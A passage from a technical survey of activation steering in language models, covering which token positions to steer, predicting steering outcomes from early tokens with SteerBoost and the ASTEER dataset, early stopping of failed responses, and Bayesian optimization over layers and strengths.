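Few experiments vary only the steered positions, and a fair comparison is hard to design. At a fixed strength, steering more tokens also increases the total amount of steering, so a difference between "last token" and "all tokens" may be due to that increase. If the researcher retunes the strength for each choice of positions, the total amounts are more comparable, but strength and position now both vary.

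Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, show how much the dose matters. They took difference-in-means vectors from the last prompt token, added them at four sets of positions, and looked for the lowest strength at which most outputs became corrupted for each set.

| Positions steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
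| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A grid of strengths that suits one choice of positions can therefore miss the usable range of another. A strength of 5 would corrupt most outputs if applied to all tokens, but might do nothing at the last prompt token. The limits may be low because steering the whole prompt corrupts how the model processes the question. The responses were only 32 tokens long, so the limits for generated tokens could be lower in longer answers. The figures show only the strengths at which each choice fails, so they can't be used to tell which choice steers best.

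Zhu and Zhu (2026, *One Token Can Be Enough*) come closest to answering that question. They kept the layer and direction fixed, started at the last prompt token, and varied how many tokens they steered. For each duration, they chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a test of general ability. Across four models and five tasks, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control from steering the whole response, and did less harm to general ability. Steering the whole response gave stronger control in some cases.

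Zhu and Zhu chose from only four strengths, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. With steps that large, some durations may have been tested closer to their best strength than others. On OLMo 3 7B, they also plotted the results for one token, five tokens and full steering across strengths, and the short interventions still gave the better trade-off.

They also worked out how to exchange positions for strength. For one attention head, adding a vector at strength λ to several tokens has about the same effect as adding it to a single token j at strength β:

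β = λ · (total attention on the steered tokens) / (attention on token j)

If the model steers 128 tokens at strength 0.1 and attends to them equally, steering one token alone needs a strength of 12.8 to match the effect. If token j gets half of the attention, steering it alone needs a strength of 0.2. In tests on 100 examples, the predicted strength gave the closest match in the head's output. Zhu and Zhu don't recommend this strength as the final choice, because matching the effect of full steering may also reproduce its damage.

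*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) has the cleanest design because it varies only which tokens are steered, keeping the direction, layer, strength and number of steered tokens fixed. But it compares ways of choosing tokens during generation and doesn't compare steering the prompt with steering the response. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a random share of the positions, which gives another way to trade strength against fluency. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that a prompt can change activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so a uniform strength may be a poor model of how instructions work.

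*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares steering the prompt tokens, the response tokens and both. Steering the prompt tokens accounted for most of the drop in refusals, and steering the response tokens as well made the drop larger. These models fill in masked tokens over several passes rather than writing from left to right, so the result may not hold for ordinary language models.

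No result here compares intervening on the last prompt token, all generated tokens and all tokens using the same vector, with the strength finely tuned for each choice and long responses graded for both concept and quality. Until someone runs that comparison, the last prompt token and all generated tokens are both reasonable candidates, each with its own strength grid.

### What a next-token measurement misses

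A next-token measurement covers one step of a response that may have hundreds. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes the divergence of a whole response as a sum:

KL(whole response) = Σ over t of the expected KL at token t

If the average is 0.05 per token, a response of 256 tokens has a total divergence of 12.8. The average is hard to know in advance, because each term depends on the text the steered model has written so far. Measuring the first token gives only the first term. Running the steered model over ordinary web text covers many tokens, but not the unusual text that steering produces.

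Small risks add up in the same way. Suppose that steering gives the model a 1% chance at each token of falling into a loop it can't leave. The first token would look almost normal, but 92% of responses would be looping within 256 tokens. With a 0.1% chance per token, 23% would be.

The concept can also build up, with or without further steering. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering only the last prompt token made the model write "Sorry", and it then continued the refusal without more steering because the word was now in its context. A next-token measurement would have detected that effect, but not the one in their mathematics tasks, where steering at the start changed the format of the final answer, which came only after the model's reasoning.

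A KL limit on the next token is therefore more useful for rejecting strengths than for approving them. If a strength badly distorts the first token, the output is unlikely to recover, but a strength that passes may still fail later or never produce the concept. Letting the steered model write a few tokens, as Fan and colleagues do, captures the start of this build-up.

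## Can the first few generated tokens predict the whole response?

The first few tokens are enough to recognize most over-steered responses, but they are less reliable for telling a successful response from one in which the concept never appears. Fan and colleagues trained a predictor called SteerBoost on the model's internal states over the first six tokens. They used it to find working strengths while generating about a tenth as much text as an exhaustive search. That figure excludes the predictor's training data, which for difference-in-means vectors came from more than 300,000 complete, labelled responses per model.

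### The ASTEER dataset

To train the predictor, Fan and colleagues built ASTEER, a dataset with many examples of successful and failed steering. It combines 150 concepts with 50 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Fifty concepts are low-level features of form, such as emojis or uppercase letters; fifty are mid-level, such as sarcasm or asking a clarifying question; and fifty are high-level, such as answering as a lawyer would.

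They steered Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with two types of vector, both built from 50 texts with the concept and 50 without it. One was the usual difference-in-means vector, which they tried at 45 strengths. The other, a probe vector, came from a trained linear classifier, and they tried it at 18 strengths. The total is:

150 × 50 × (45 + 18) × 3 = 1,417,500 responses

GPT-5-nano labeled each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered. An under-steered response answers the prompt but lacks the concept, while a successful one answers the prompt and shows the concept. An over-steered response no longer answers the prompt, however strongly it shows the concept, so a reply made only of emojis counts as over-steered. Three people checked 600 of the labels, and their judgments agreed with the labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect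 agreement.

On average, responses go from under-steered to successful to over-steered as the steering strength increases. The table gives the percentage of successful responses, leaving out cases where the model already showed the concept without steering.

| Model and vector | All concepts | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, difference-in-means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
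| Qwen3 1.7B, probe | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, difference-in-means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, probe | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, difference-in-means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, probe | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

These rates are low partly because they average over the whole grid, including strengths far too weak or too strong. They don't measure how many prompts have at least one strength that works. They also depend on the grid, so they are a poor basis for comparing the two types of vector.

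Steering toward low-level concepts succeeds about half as often as steering toward the others. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture surface features less well than meaning. A constant vector also seems poorly suited to some of these concepts. To write exactly three bullet points, for instance, a model has to start a list and then stop it, but the vector pushes the same way throughout.

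The range of effective strengths varies widely between concepts, both in where it lies and in how wide it is, but varies less between prompts.

### How SteerBoost makes a prediction

SteerBoost predicts the outcome of steering for a single prompt, concept and strength. The steered model generates six tokens, and the unsteered model then processes the prompt and those tokens in a single forward pass. Because both runs contain identical text, any difference between their internal states comes from the steering vector.

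SteerBoost compares the two runs at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6, and at the steering layer and the layers 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 above it. That makes 28 positions. Call the residual stream at one position h̃ in the steered run and h in the unsteered run. Four features describe the geometry there:

| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Steering affinity | cos(h̃, v) | How closely the steered state points along the steering vector |
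| Deviation alignment | cos(h̃ − h, v) | How closely the change caused by steering points along the vector |
| Deviation norm | ‖h̃ − h‖ | How large that change is |
| Directional similarity | cos(h̃, h) | How much of the original direction remains |

In an invented example with two coordinates, v is (1, 0) and the strength is 4. At the steering layer, h is (3, 4), so h̃ is (7, 4). Ten layers higher, h is (6, 8) and h̃ is (12, 5).

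| Layer | Steering affinity | Deviation alignment | Deviation norm | Directional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering layer | 0.87 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| Ten layers higher | 0.92 | 0.89 | 6.7 | 0.86 |

The later layers have enlarged the change and turned it slightly away from v. The model's response is visible only at these higher layers, because at the steering layer the change is always α·v, so deviation alignment is 1 and deviation norm is the strength times the vector's length.

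Three more features track how the push develops during generation by comparing the deviation norm, directional similarity and deviation alignment at a later token with their values at the first token. If the deviation norm in the example grows from 6.7 at token 1 to 13.4 at token 4, the ratio is 2. SteerBoost also uses the strength, the vector's length, and summary statistics such as the mean and maximum across positions.

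All these numbers go into gradient-boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Together, the trees output a probability for each of the three labels.

### How accurate are the predictions?

Fan and colleagues trained SteerBoost on 120 concepts and held out the other 30. For the 120 training concepts, they tested it on prompts not used in training. They scored its predictions with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. F1 combines precision (how often a predicted label is correct) with recall (the share of true cases the predictor finds). A predictor that always picks the most common label has a macro-F1 of at most 0.33.

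| Model and vector | Seen concepts, all features | Seen concepts, strength and length only | Unseen concepts, all features | Unseen concepts, geometry only | Unseen concepts, strength and length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, difference-in-means | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2, difference-in-means | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2, difference-in-means | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
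| Qwen3, probe | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2, probe | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2, probe | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The columns for strength and vector length matter because both values are known before the model generates any text. On seen concepts they predict surprisingly well, and on Llama they come within 0.03 of the full predictor or beat it. This is probably because each concept's vector has its own length, so the trees can identify the concept from the length and fit the strengths that worked for it. This doesn't work for new concepts, where including the hidden states adds between 0.08 and 0.17. The geometry features do about as well on new concepts as the full set.

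SteerBoost correctly identifies 87–93% of over-steered responses and 68–77% of under-steered ones, but it misclassifies 20–37% of successful responses as under-steered. A user who raised the strength after every prediction of under-steering would sometimes move away from a setting that already worked.

For difference-in-means vectors, the first two tokens account for more than 75% of the feature importance, which measures how much each feature improves the trees' decisions. Two tokens might be enough, which would cut the generation needed for prediction by two-thirds. The ablations don't show whether they are, because they remove groups of features but always keep the same four tokens. The importance is spread fairly evenly over the layers. Steering affinity and deviation alignment are the most important features, so the direction of the change predicts the outcome better than its size does.

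A simpler alternative is to train a linear classifier on the steered hidden state at a single token and layer. Fan and colleagues found that the best of the 28 positions was competitive with SteerBoost on seen concepts, but which position was best depended on the model and the type of vector. On unseen concepts, these classifiers lost 9–13 points of macro-F1 on a 100-point scale. SteerBoost lost 3–6 points with probe vectors and 7–12 with difference-in-means vectors, so its advantage in generalizing is clearer for probe vectors.

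SteerBoost retained some predictive ability when trained on one type of vector and tested on the other. This test used only Qwen3 and excluded strength and vector length, but the deviation norm at the steering layer equals their product, so the predictor still had some information about the dose.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) had earlier predicted a continuous quality score, the concept score multiplied by coherence, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts at layer 12 and had the models continue the words "I think" for 30 tokens. One of their signals was the branching factor, the exponential of the next-token entropy, or roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. Another was how far steering moved the residual stream's logit-lens reading towards the steering vector's own. Together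 with steering strength, the signals explained 47% of the variation in one judge's scores and 54% in another's.

Those signals summarize all 30 tokens that the judges scored, so the method reduces judging but not generation. Its predictions also depend on the judge's scale. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.84, but their averages were 0.40 and 0.22, so a cutoff tuned to one judge would not suit the other.

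### Searching for a working strength

Fan and colleagues used SteerBoost to choose a strength for each prompt-concept pair. It estimates the probability of success at each of 45 strengths and ranks the strengths by that probability. The steered model then writes a full response at each strength in that order, until the judge labels one successful or K attempts have been made.

The predictions require generating 45 × 6 = 270 tokens before the first full response. At K = 20, the search succeeded about 98% as often as trying every strength and generated about 11% as many tokens. It used about 40% as many tokens as an ascending search, which starts at the lowest strength and stops at the first success. Results on unseen concepts were slightly worse.

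To see what these percentages mean, suppose that every full response has 256 tokens:

| Search | Tokens per prompt and concept | Equivalent full responses |
|---|---|---|
| Every strength | 11,520 | 45 |
| Ascending, stop at first success | about 3,170 | 12.4 |
| SteerBoost, K = 20 | about 1,270 | 5 |

SteerBoost's total is the 270 prediction tokens plus, on average, about four full responses. If none of the 20 attempts works on a prompt, the total rises to 270 + 20 × 256 = 5,390 tokens.

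The comparison leaves out bisection, which needs no trained predictor. A response labeled under-steered calls for more strength and one labeled over-steered for less, so a user can start in the middle of the grid and halve the remaining range after each response. If the outcomes for a prompt run in order from under-steered to successful to over-steered, bisection finds a success among 45 strengths in at most six responses, or 1,536 tokens. Individual prompts may break that order even though the averages follow it, and then bisection could miss a narrow working range. Someone would have to test how often that happens before concluding that SteerBoost is worth training.

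The stopping rule also affects which strength a search returns. An ascending search returns the weakest strength that works, which is reasonable when the user wants to disturb the model as little as possible, while a descending search returns the strongest. SteerBoost returns the first success in order of predicted probability, which may not be the best response because the label is only pass or fail.

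Most users want one strength for a concept rather than a new one for every prompt. They could average SteerBoost's predicted probabilities over many prompts and fully evaluate the few strengths with the highest averages. For 100 prompts and 45 strengths, the predictions would take 27,000 tokens, about as many as one full evaluation. Fan and colleagues did not test this. Because SteerBoost often misclassifies successful steering as under-steering, the averages might favour strengths that are slightly too high.

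### Training data, layers and judges

ASTEER contains 337,500 difference-in-means responses for each model. Generating and labelling the data for one model and one type of vector took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs, or 540 GPU-hours. Compared with trying every strength, SteerBoost saves the equivalent of about 40 full responses per prompt and concept, so it would take about 8,400 searches to save as many responses as ASTEER contains for one model. Compared with an ascending search, it saves about seven, so it would take roughly 45,000 searches, or 450 concepts with 100 prompts each.

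The up-front work could be worthwhile for a laboratory that steers one model towards hundreds of concepts, especially if a smaller training set works nearly as well, but not for a researcher with 20 concepts. A lack of labels can also make the method unusable. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) includes SteerBoost's geometry features as a planned baseline but reports no result for them, because its experiments did not produce a success label for each example.

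Hundia and colleagues point out that this work shortens the search for a strength but not for a layer. ASTEER steers at one fixed layer. Running the predictions at 22 layers would take 5,940 tokens per prompt, the length of 23 full responses, while running them at three layers chosen by d′ would take 810. SteerBoost's features describe layers by their distance from the steering layer, so a user can compute them for any steering layer with enough layers above it. It is not yet known whether a predictor trained at one steering layer stays accurate at another.

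The search still needs a judge for every full response it generates, and because it stops at the first success, each failed response is another chance for a false success. Suppose the judge passes 2% of failed responses. After four failures, the chance of at least one false success is 8%, and after 44 it is 59%. Exhaustive search is more prone to this error, so its success rate may be somewhat inflated. Grading new responses generated at the chosen strength would test whether it works before a user relies on it.

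### Failures that start later

A response can go wrong well after its sixth token. For example, the looping Gemma reply from Hundia and colleagues opens with "I'm ready to give it a go!" and only later begins to repeat itself. Hidden states can show signs of failure before the text does, and SteerBoost's high recall for over-steering suggests that they often do. But SteerBoost's training labels cover only responses as long as those in ASTEER, so it may be less accurate on much longer ones.

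Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, studied a much longer case. For an art installation based on a Joseph Conrad novella, they had Llama 3.2 3B continue a sea story from its own output, in passages of up to 150 tokens, while steering it between calm and storm. The next passage was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten that had drifted from the story, become incoherent or lapsed into chatbot replies. A failure that begins late can therefore persist, and the opening tokens may show no sign of it.

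Steering was only part of the cause of the degenerate passages. A judge classed 50% of passages as degenerate without steering and 65% with a standard form of it. A small model's output can degenerate from length alone, so a test of long responses needs an unsteered comparison of the same length.

However, long responses don't always get worse. *VERS* (2026) steers a reasoning model away from expressions of doubt by adding a vector at each paragraph break, about 36 times per answer. This removed 99–100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell as the answers went on. The answers may have stayed stable partly because steering only at paragraph breaks changes far fewer tokens than steering throughout.

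When a model samples its tokens at random, even a perfect reading of its early states cannot always predict the response. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* sampled ten responses to each prompt from four unsteered reasoning models. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced both outcomes, such as complying in one response and refusing in another. In one example, the model complied 70% of the time after an opening sentence that began with "Okay", but 40% of the time after one that began with "Alright". The best possible predictor at that point would be right 70% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

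The outcome became easier to predict as the response continued. Linear probes on the activations at the end of each sentence identified the more likely behaviour with 64–91% accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers did worse, especially early in the reasoning. Difference-in-means vectors also often come from finished responses, so a high steering affinity at the first token may be weak evidence of what the model will do. SteerBoost partly avoids this problem because it learns from the outcomes of real steered responses.

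### Stopping a response partway

The number of tokens needed for a prediction can vary from run to run. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a rule for testing AI agents that stops a run once the predictor's confidence in the final score is high enough. This shortens individual runs, whereas dropping weak settings after a few prompts avoids running the remaining prompts on those settings.

In *Divergent Paths* (2026), stopping a run when the predicted probability passed 0.9 ended 45% and 37% of runs early on two benchmarks for agents that use tools. The predictions for those runs were right 84% and 90% of the time, and the rule saved 20% and 16% of all steps. The predictor was overconfident on the first benchmark, since its 84% accuracy was below the 0.9 threshold. On a third benchmark, its predictions were close to chance, but it was seldom confident enough to stop a run.

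Early rejection is safer when more of the response has been generated. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) presents a method that scores partial solutions to reasoning problems and abandons the weak ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability of rejecting the best solution falls exponentially as the partial solutions get longer. In its experiments, the method cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering performance. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early stopping helps less when the result depends heavily on something that happens late.

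For steering, this is a reason to stop over-steered responses early and let the rest continue. Over-steering is the easiest failure to detect, and the results of Wei and colleagues suggest that text rarely recovers once it has broken down. Simple checks for repeated phrases at 32, 64 and 128 tokens would catch many loops without a trained predictor. If 40% of responses were looping by token 64, stopping them there would save 30% of the tokens in a 256-token evaluation. The stopped responses must still count as failures, or the setting will look better than it is.

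Quality checks can also reject responses that show the concept. When Wei and colleagues discarded candidates that a probe flagged as degenerate, the number of degenerate passages fell by a factor of two to three in their runs with the longest context. But the correlation between the story's measured and target storminess fell from 0.96 to 0.79 in the runs that followed the novella paragraph by paragraph.

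Predicted under-steering is a weaker reason to stop, because the concept may still appear later. For example, one concept in ASTEER is a response that ends with a question, so the judge can't assess whether the steering worked until the last sentence.

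## How should a limited number of full rollouts be spent?

Measurements that take little compute can shorten the list of settings, but finding the best remaining one still requires generating and judging responses. There are two main ways to reduce this work. An optimizer can use earlier results to choose which setting to test next, and an elimination scheme can drop weak settings after a few prompts. In tests on 20 concepts and three models, Robertson and colleagues found that an optimizer needed 13.7 full evaluations on average to come close to its best result, but only 8.2 when they limited it to 15 promising layers.

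### Bayesian optimization

A grid search makes no use of its own results. If a strength of 4 produces gibberish at layers 20 and 22, the grid still tests it at layer 21. Bayesian optimization learns from each result by repeating a short loop:

1. Evaluate a few settings in full, usually chosen at random.
2. Fit a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far.
3. Use the surrogate to pick the most promising untested setting, and evaluate it in full.
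4. Add the result and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The rule for picking the next setting has to balance two aims. Exploitation means testing close to the best settings so far, and exploration means testing where little is known. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes two common rules. One picks the setting with the highest probability of beating a target. The other picks the setting with the highest expected improvement, which also takes into account how large the gain might be. If the surrogate predicts a utility of μ with a standard deviation of σ, and the best utility so far is f, then:

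expected improvement = (μ − f) · Φ(Z) + σ · φ(Z), where Z = (μ − f) / σ

Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. In this invented example, the best utility so far is 80.

| Candidate | Predicted utility | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 80 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the current best setting | 82 | 1 | 98% | 2.0 |
| In a part of the model not yet tested | 76 | 10 | 34% | 2.3 |

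The probability rule picks the safe candidate, while expected improvement picks the uncertain one because it could turn out to be much better.

### The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator

Robertson and colleagues used the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), the standard method in the Optuna software library. TPE divides the finished trials into a small good group and a larger bad group, then looks for settings that resemble the good ones more than the bad ones. It doesn't predict a utility for each setting.

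Suppose that eight trials have given these invented results:

| Layer | Strength | Utility | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 88 | Good |
| 30 | 3 | 84 | Good |
| 20 | 2 | 74 | Bad |
| 15 | 4 | 55 | Bad |
| 40 | 4 | 52 | Bad |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | Bad |
| 45 | 2 | 50 | Bad |
| 35 | 1 | 49 | Bad |

A Parzen estimator turns each group into a smooth density by placing a small hill over every trial and averaging the hills. Here, each hill has a height of 1 at its own trial and falls off with distance:

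height = exp(−½ · [(difference in layer / 5)² + (difference in strength)²])

TPE draws candidates from the good density and computes the ratio of the good density to the bad density for each one.

| Candidate | Good density | Bad density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28, strength 3 | 0.88 | 0.046 | 19 |
| Layer 22, strength 3 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 4.0 |
| Layer 38, strength 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

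The next trial is therefore layer 28 at a strength of 3. (The real algorithm also adds a flat background to both densities, so that regions without trials keep some chance of selection.)

Maximizing this ratio amounts to maximizing the probability of landing in the good group, which is why Watanabe describes TPE as a method that tends to search locally. A smaller good group leads to more exploration. After 50 trials, one common rule puts 15% of them, or eight, in the good group. Another uses a quarter of the square root of the number of trials, which gives two. On a test function with several peaks and valleys, the square-root rule found the best region after about 100 evaluations, while the 15% rule took about 500.

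By default, Optuna fits separate densities for layer and strength, unless the user turns on its multivariate option. Van der Weij and colleagues found that the best strength was 10 at layer 10 but 2 at layer 15. In a case like this, the search could combine layer 15 from one good trial with a strength of 10 from the other, which is five times too strong.

A surrogate helps little when the budget is very small, because Optuna picks its first ten trials at random by default. *Fusion Steering* (2025) ran only five trials for each prompt, in some cases to tune a separate strength and mixing weight for each of three groups of layers. Under Optuna's default, this is the same as trying five random settings and keeping the best. The search also scored each trial partly by how much the output overlapped with the correct answer to the same question, which a user would not have in practice.

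### Gaussian processes

The main alternative surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar settings have similar utilities and gives every untested setting a predicted utility and an uncertainty, as in the expected-improvement example. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a Gaussian process models the score given the setting, while TPE models the settings given whether the score was good.

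*BORE* (2021) lists two advantages of TPE. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of trials, while that of a Gaussian process grows with the cube, and it can handle mixtures of continuous and discrete choices. The difference in computing time hardly matters for steering, because 50 cubed is only 125,000 operations, which take negligible time compared with the four and a half minutes for one evaluation. Handling discrete choices matters more, since a shortlist of layers may have gaps and the best strength may change abruptly from one layer to the next.

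Robertson and colleagues compared TPE with a coarse grid on Gemma 3 27B. The grid had 39 settings, covering every fifth layer at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. TPE overtook it after about 15 trials on average. However, TPE could use strengths up to 4.5, and eight of the 20 concepts did best at strengths above 3, so part of its lead came from its wider range. Random sampling over the same range would have been a fairer baseline.

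### Restricting the search to well-aligned layers

Even a good optimizer wastes trials on hopeless layers, so Robertson and colleagues removed most of them in advance. They ranked layers by prompt-boundary alignment, which measures whether the contrastive pairs agree on a direction just before the model starts to write. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 differences at the last prompt token. Alignment is the average cosine similarity over all 124,750 ways of pairing those differences:

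A = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

This is almost the same as directional agreement, which compares each difference with the overall average. If every difference has length one, directional agreement is close to √A, so an alignment of 0.25 corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5. LayerNavigator's consistency term would therefore rank the layers in nearly the same order if it used the same activations.

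The steering vectors were computed from activations averaged over the response tokens, because Robertson and colleagues found that these steered better. The layers were ranked using activations from a different part of the text.

They ran TPE for 50 trials over all layers and nine strengths, then again over only the 15 best-aligned layers, with three random seeds each. On Llama 3.3 70B, the restriction cuts the number of settings from 720 to 135. Their main measure was the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility found in the run. Averaged over the three models, this number fell from 13.7 (±10.7) to 8.2 (±8.0). The best utility changed by only 0.16 points on average and improved in 58% of runs. The improvement was largest on Llama 3.3 70B, with 43% fewer trials and a gain of 0.8 points.

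A user who doesn't know the best result can't tell when a search has reached 95% of it, so the practical benefit of the restriction is that the user can budget fewer trials. The number of trials needed varies widely, so many searches would still be below 95% after eight. A budget one standard deviation above the average is about 16 trials with the restriction and 24 without it. On Gemma 3 27B, these would take about 73 and 110 minutes, compared with 42 hours for the full sweep.

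Reaching 95% of the best utility is also easier than it sounds, because a coherent answer without the concept already has a utility of about 49. If the best setting scores 90, then 95% of that is 85.5, which requires 89% of the improvement from 49 to 90. For evil on Llama 3.3 70B, the best utility was only 59.9, so reaching 95% of it requires about 72% of the improvement, assuming the same starting point of 49.

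It isn't clear how much TPE itself contributes. If Robertson and colleagues kept Optuna's default of ten random trials, the restricted search was on average already near its best before TPE's density estimates began to guide it. Most of the gain would then come from choosing good layers, and random sampling within those layers might do about as well as TPE.

### Concept granularity

Some concepts took many trials even in well-aligned layers. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this happens when the concept's direction changes from question to question, so that no single vector suits every question. To measure it, they define concept granularity:

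G = γ / A

γ is the average cosine similarity between differences that share a question but use different instructions, and A is the alignment over all pairs. They compute the ratio at each layer and average it over the layers.

Suppose differences from the same question have an average similarity of 0.6. If differences from separate questions also average 0.6, the granularity is 1. If they average 0.5, the granularity is about 1.2, because more than 99% of all pairs come from separate questions. In that case, the instructions produce differences in similar directions within each question, but the shared direction changes between questions.

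Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, higher granularity was only moderately correlated with lower utility and slower searches. The correlation with the best utility was −0.46, labeled Pearson in the abstract and Spearman in the main text. The correlation with the number of trials was 0.44 (Pearson) in the abstract and 0.37 (Spearman) in the main text. The main text also attributes each of its two results to a single model, but the reported p-values are consistent with all 60 observations rather than the 20 for one model.

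The correlation doesn't seem to come from differences in average granularity and utility between the three pooled models, because it is also negative within each model. Using the best utilities that Robertson and colleagues list, the rank correlation is −0.38 within Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 within Llama 3.3 70B and −0.51 within Gemma 2 2B. Granularity is therefore a reasonable warning that a concept may be hard to steer, but it's too imprecise to set the number of trials for each concept.

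Low granularity is not always a good sign either. It can fall below 1 because some pairs from different questions share the same instructions, while pairs from the same question never do. If the wording of the instructions affects the direction more than the question does, γ falls below A. Hallucination on Gemma 3 27B had the lowest granularity, 0.73, and two of its five instruction pairs pointed in a different direction from the rest.

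Robertson and colleagues also found that, on average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the instructions for 16%, and the combination of the two for the other 42%. Pure noise would give about 20%, 1% and 79%, so the question and the instructions both have real effects. The combination's share can't be separated from noise, because there was only one difference for each combination.

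Building the vector differently did not remove the problem. On eight concepts, giving less weight to inconsistent instructions raised average utility by 0.1 points, and dropping the most inconsistent pair lowered it by 0.7. Steering along the main direction in which the questions differed lowered it by 18.8 points, because that direction has little to do with the concept.

### When the restriction removes the best layers

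In eight of the 60 cases, the 15-layer restriction lowered the best utility by more than one point. The clearest failure was on a concept that makes Gemma 2 2B constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Alignment peaked in early layers, but the full search found its best settings at layers 24 and 25, outside the shortlist. The restricted search had to use layer 13 or 20 and scored 46–48, against 53–59 for the full search. The appendix reports this loss as 9.14 points, while the main text reports a worst loss of 10.80 across the study.

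These failures were most common when the two sets of activations disagreed about the layers. Robertson and colleagues computed alignment a second time from the response tokens and correlated the two profiles across layers. For the Golden Gate concept, the correlation was −0.05. In the 21 cases where it was below 0.2, the restriction lowered utility by 0.84 points on average, compared with 0.24 in the other 39. (Together, these imply an average loss of 0.45 points, more than the 0.16 reported in the main text but still small.)

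The remedy is to search the 15 best layers from each profile, usually 20–25 layers in total, whenever the correlation is below 0.2. This eliminated the Golden Gate loss and reduced failures from eight to four. Checking the correlation requires only stored activations, so it is worth doing before any restricted search.

The shortlist contained the best layer in 75% of cases, or 83% with the remedy, whereas 15 layers picked at random would contain it in about a third. Since final utility barely changed, the shortlist usually had another layer that worked nearly as well when it missed the best one. A fixed block of layers might also be enough. One block of 15 neighbouring layers per model would have contained the best layer in 53 of the 60 cases, or 88%. This comparison favours the blocks, because they can be chosen only after seeing the results, but a fixed range is still worth including as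 a baseline.

Robertson and colleagues report that alignment computed from response tokens failed to pick the most effective layers for the vast majority of concepts. This appears to conflict with Hundia and colleagues' finding that d′ was most reliable when they averaged activations over the response. The two scores measure different things, since d′ counts only scatter along the steering direction, while alignment falls whenever the differences point in different directions. Neither group tested the other's score, so a cautious user could search the layers that rank highest on either one.

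A limited budget can also be used to improve the vector. The differences from some instruction pairs point away from the others, and leaving those pairs out sometimes helps. Because the benefit depends on the model, Robertson and colleagues test whether to leave them out with about 12 extra evaluations, roughly a quarter of a 50-trial budget. The test supported leaving pairs out in only six of 60 cases, with gains between 0 and 3.2 points. Rescaling every difference to length one before averaging needs no such test. On Gemma 3 27B, rescaling improved 12 of 20 concepts, by up to 6.5 points, and lowered none by more than one point.

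### Searching over combinations of vectors

Bayesian optimization becomes more useful when there are more numbers to tune. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, steer with a weighted sum of five concept vectors and search for the five weights:

h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₅v₅

For reasoning tasks, the vectors represent the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness. For safety tasks, they represent concepts such as fairness and sycophancy. The layers stay fixed, and each weight can range from −2 to 2. Trying only five values of each weight would produce 3,125 combinations.

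The search uses a Gaussian process and expected improvement. It starts with 50 points spread evenly over the space, and the optimizer then chooses 350 more, for 400 queries per run. With the free-text evaluation that Robertson and colleagues use on Gemma 3 27B, 400 queries would take 30 hours. A query here takes far less time. The steered model processes 12 questions, about half of which it originally answered correctly, and the search uses the log-probabilities of the answers, most of which are a letter, a number, or Yes or No. A full run therefore takes 4,800 short evaluations, with no long responses and no judge.

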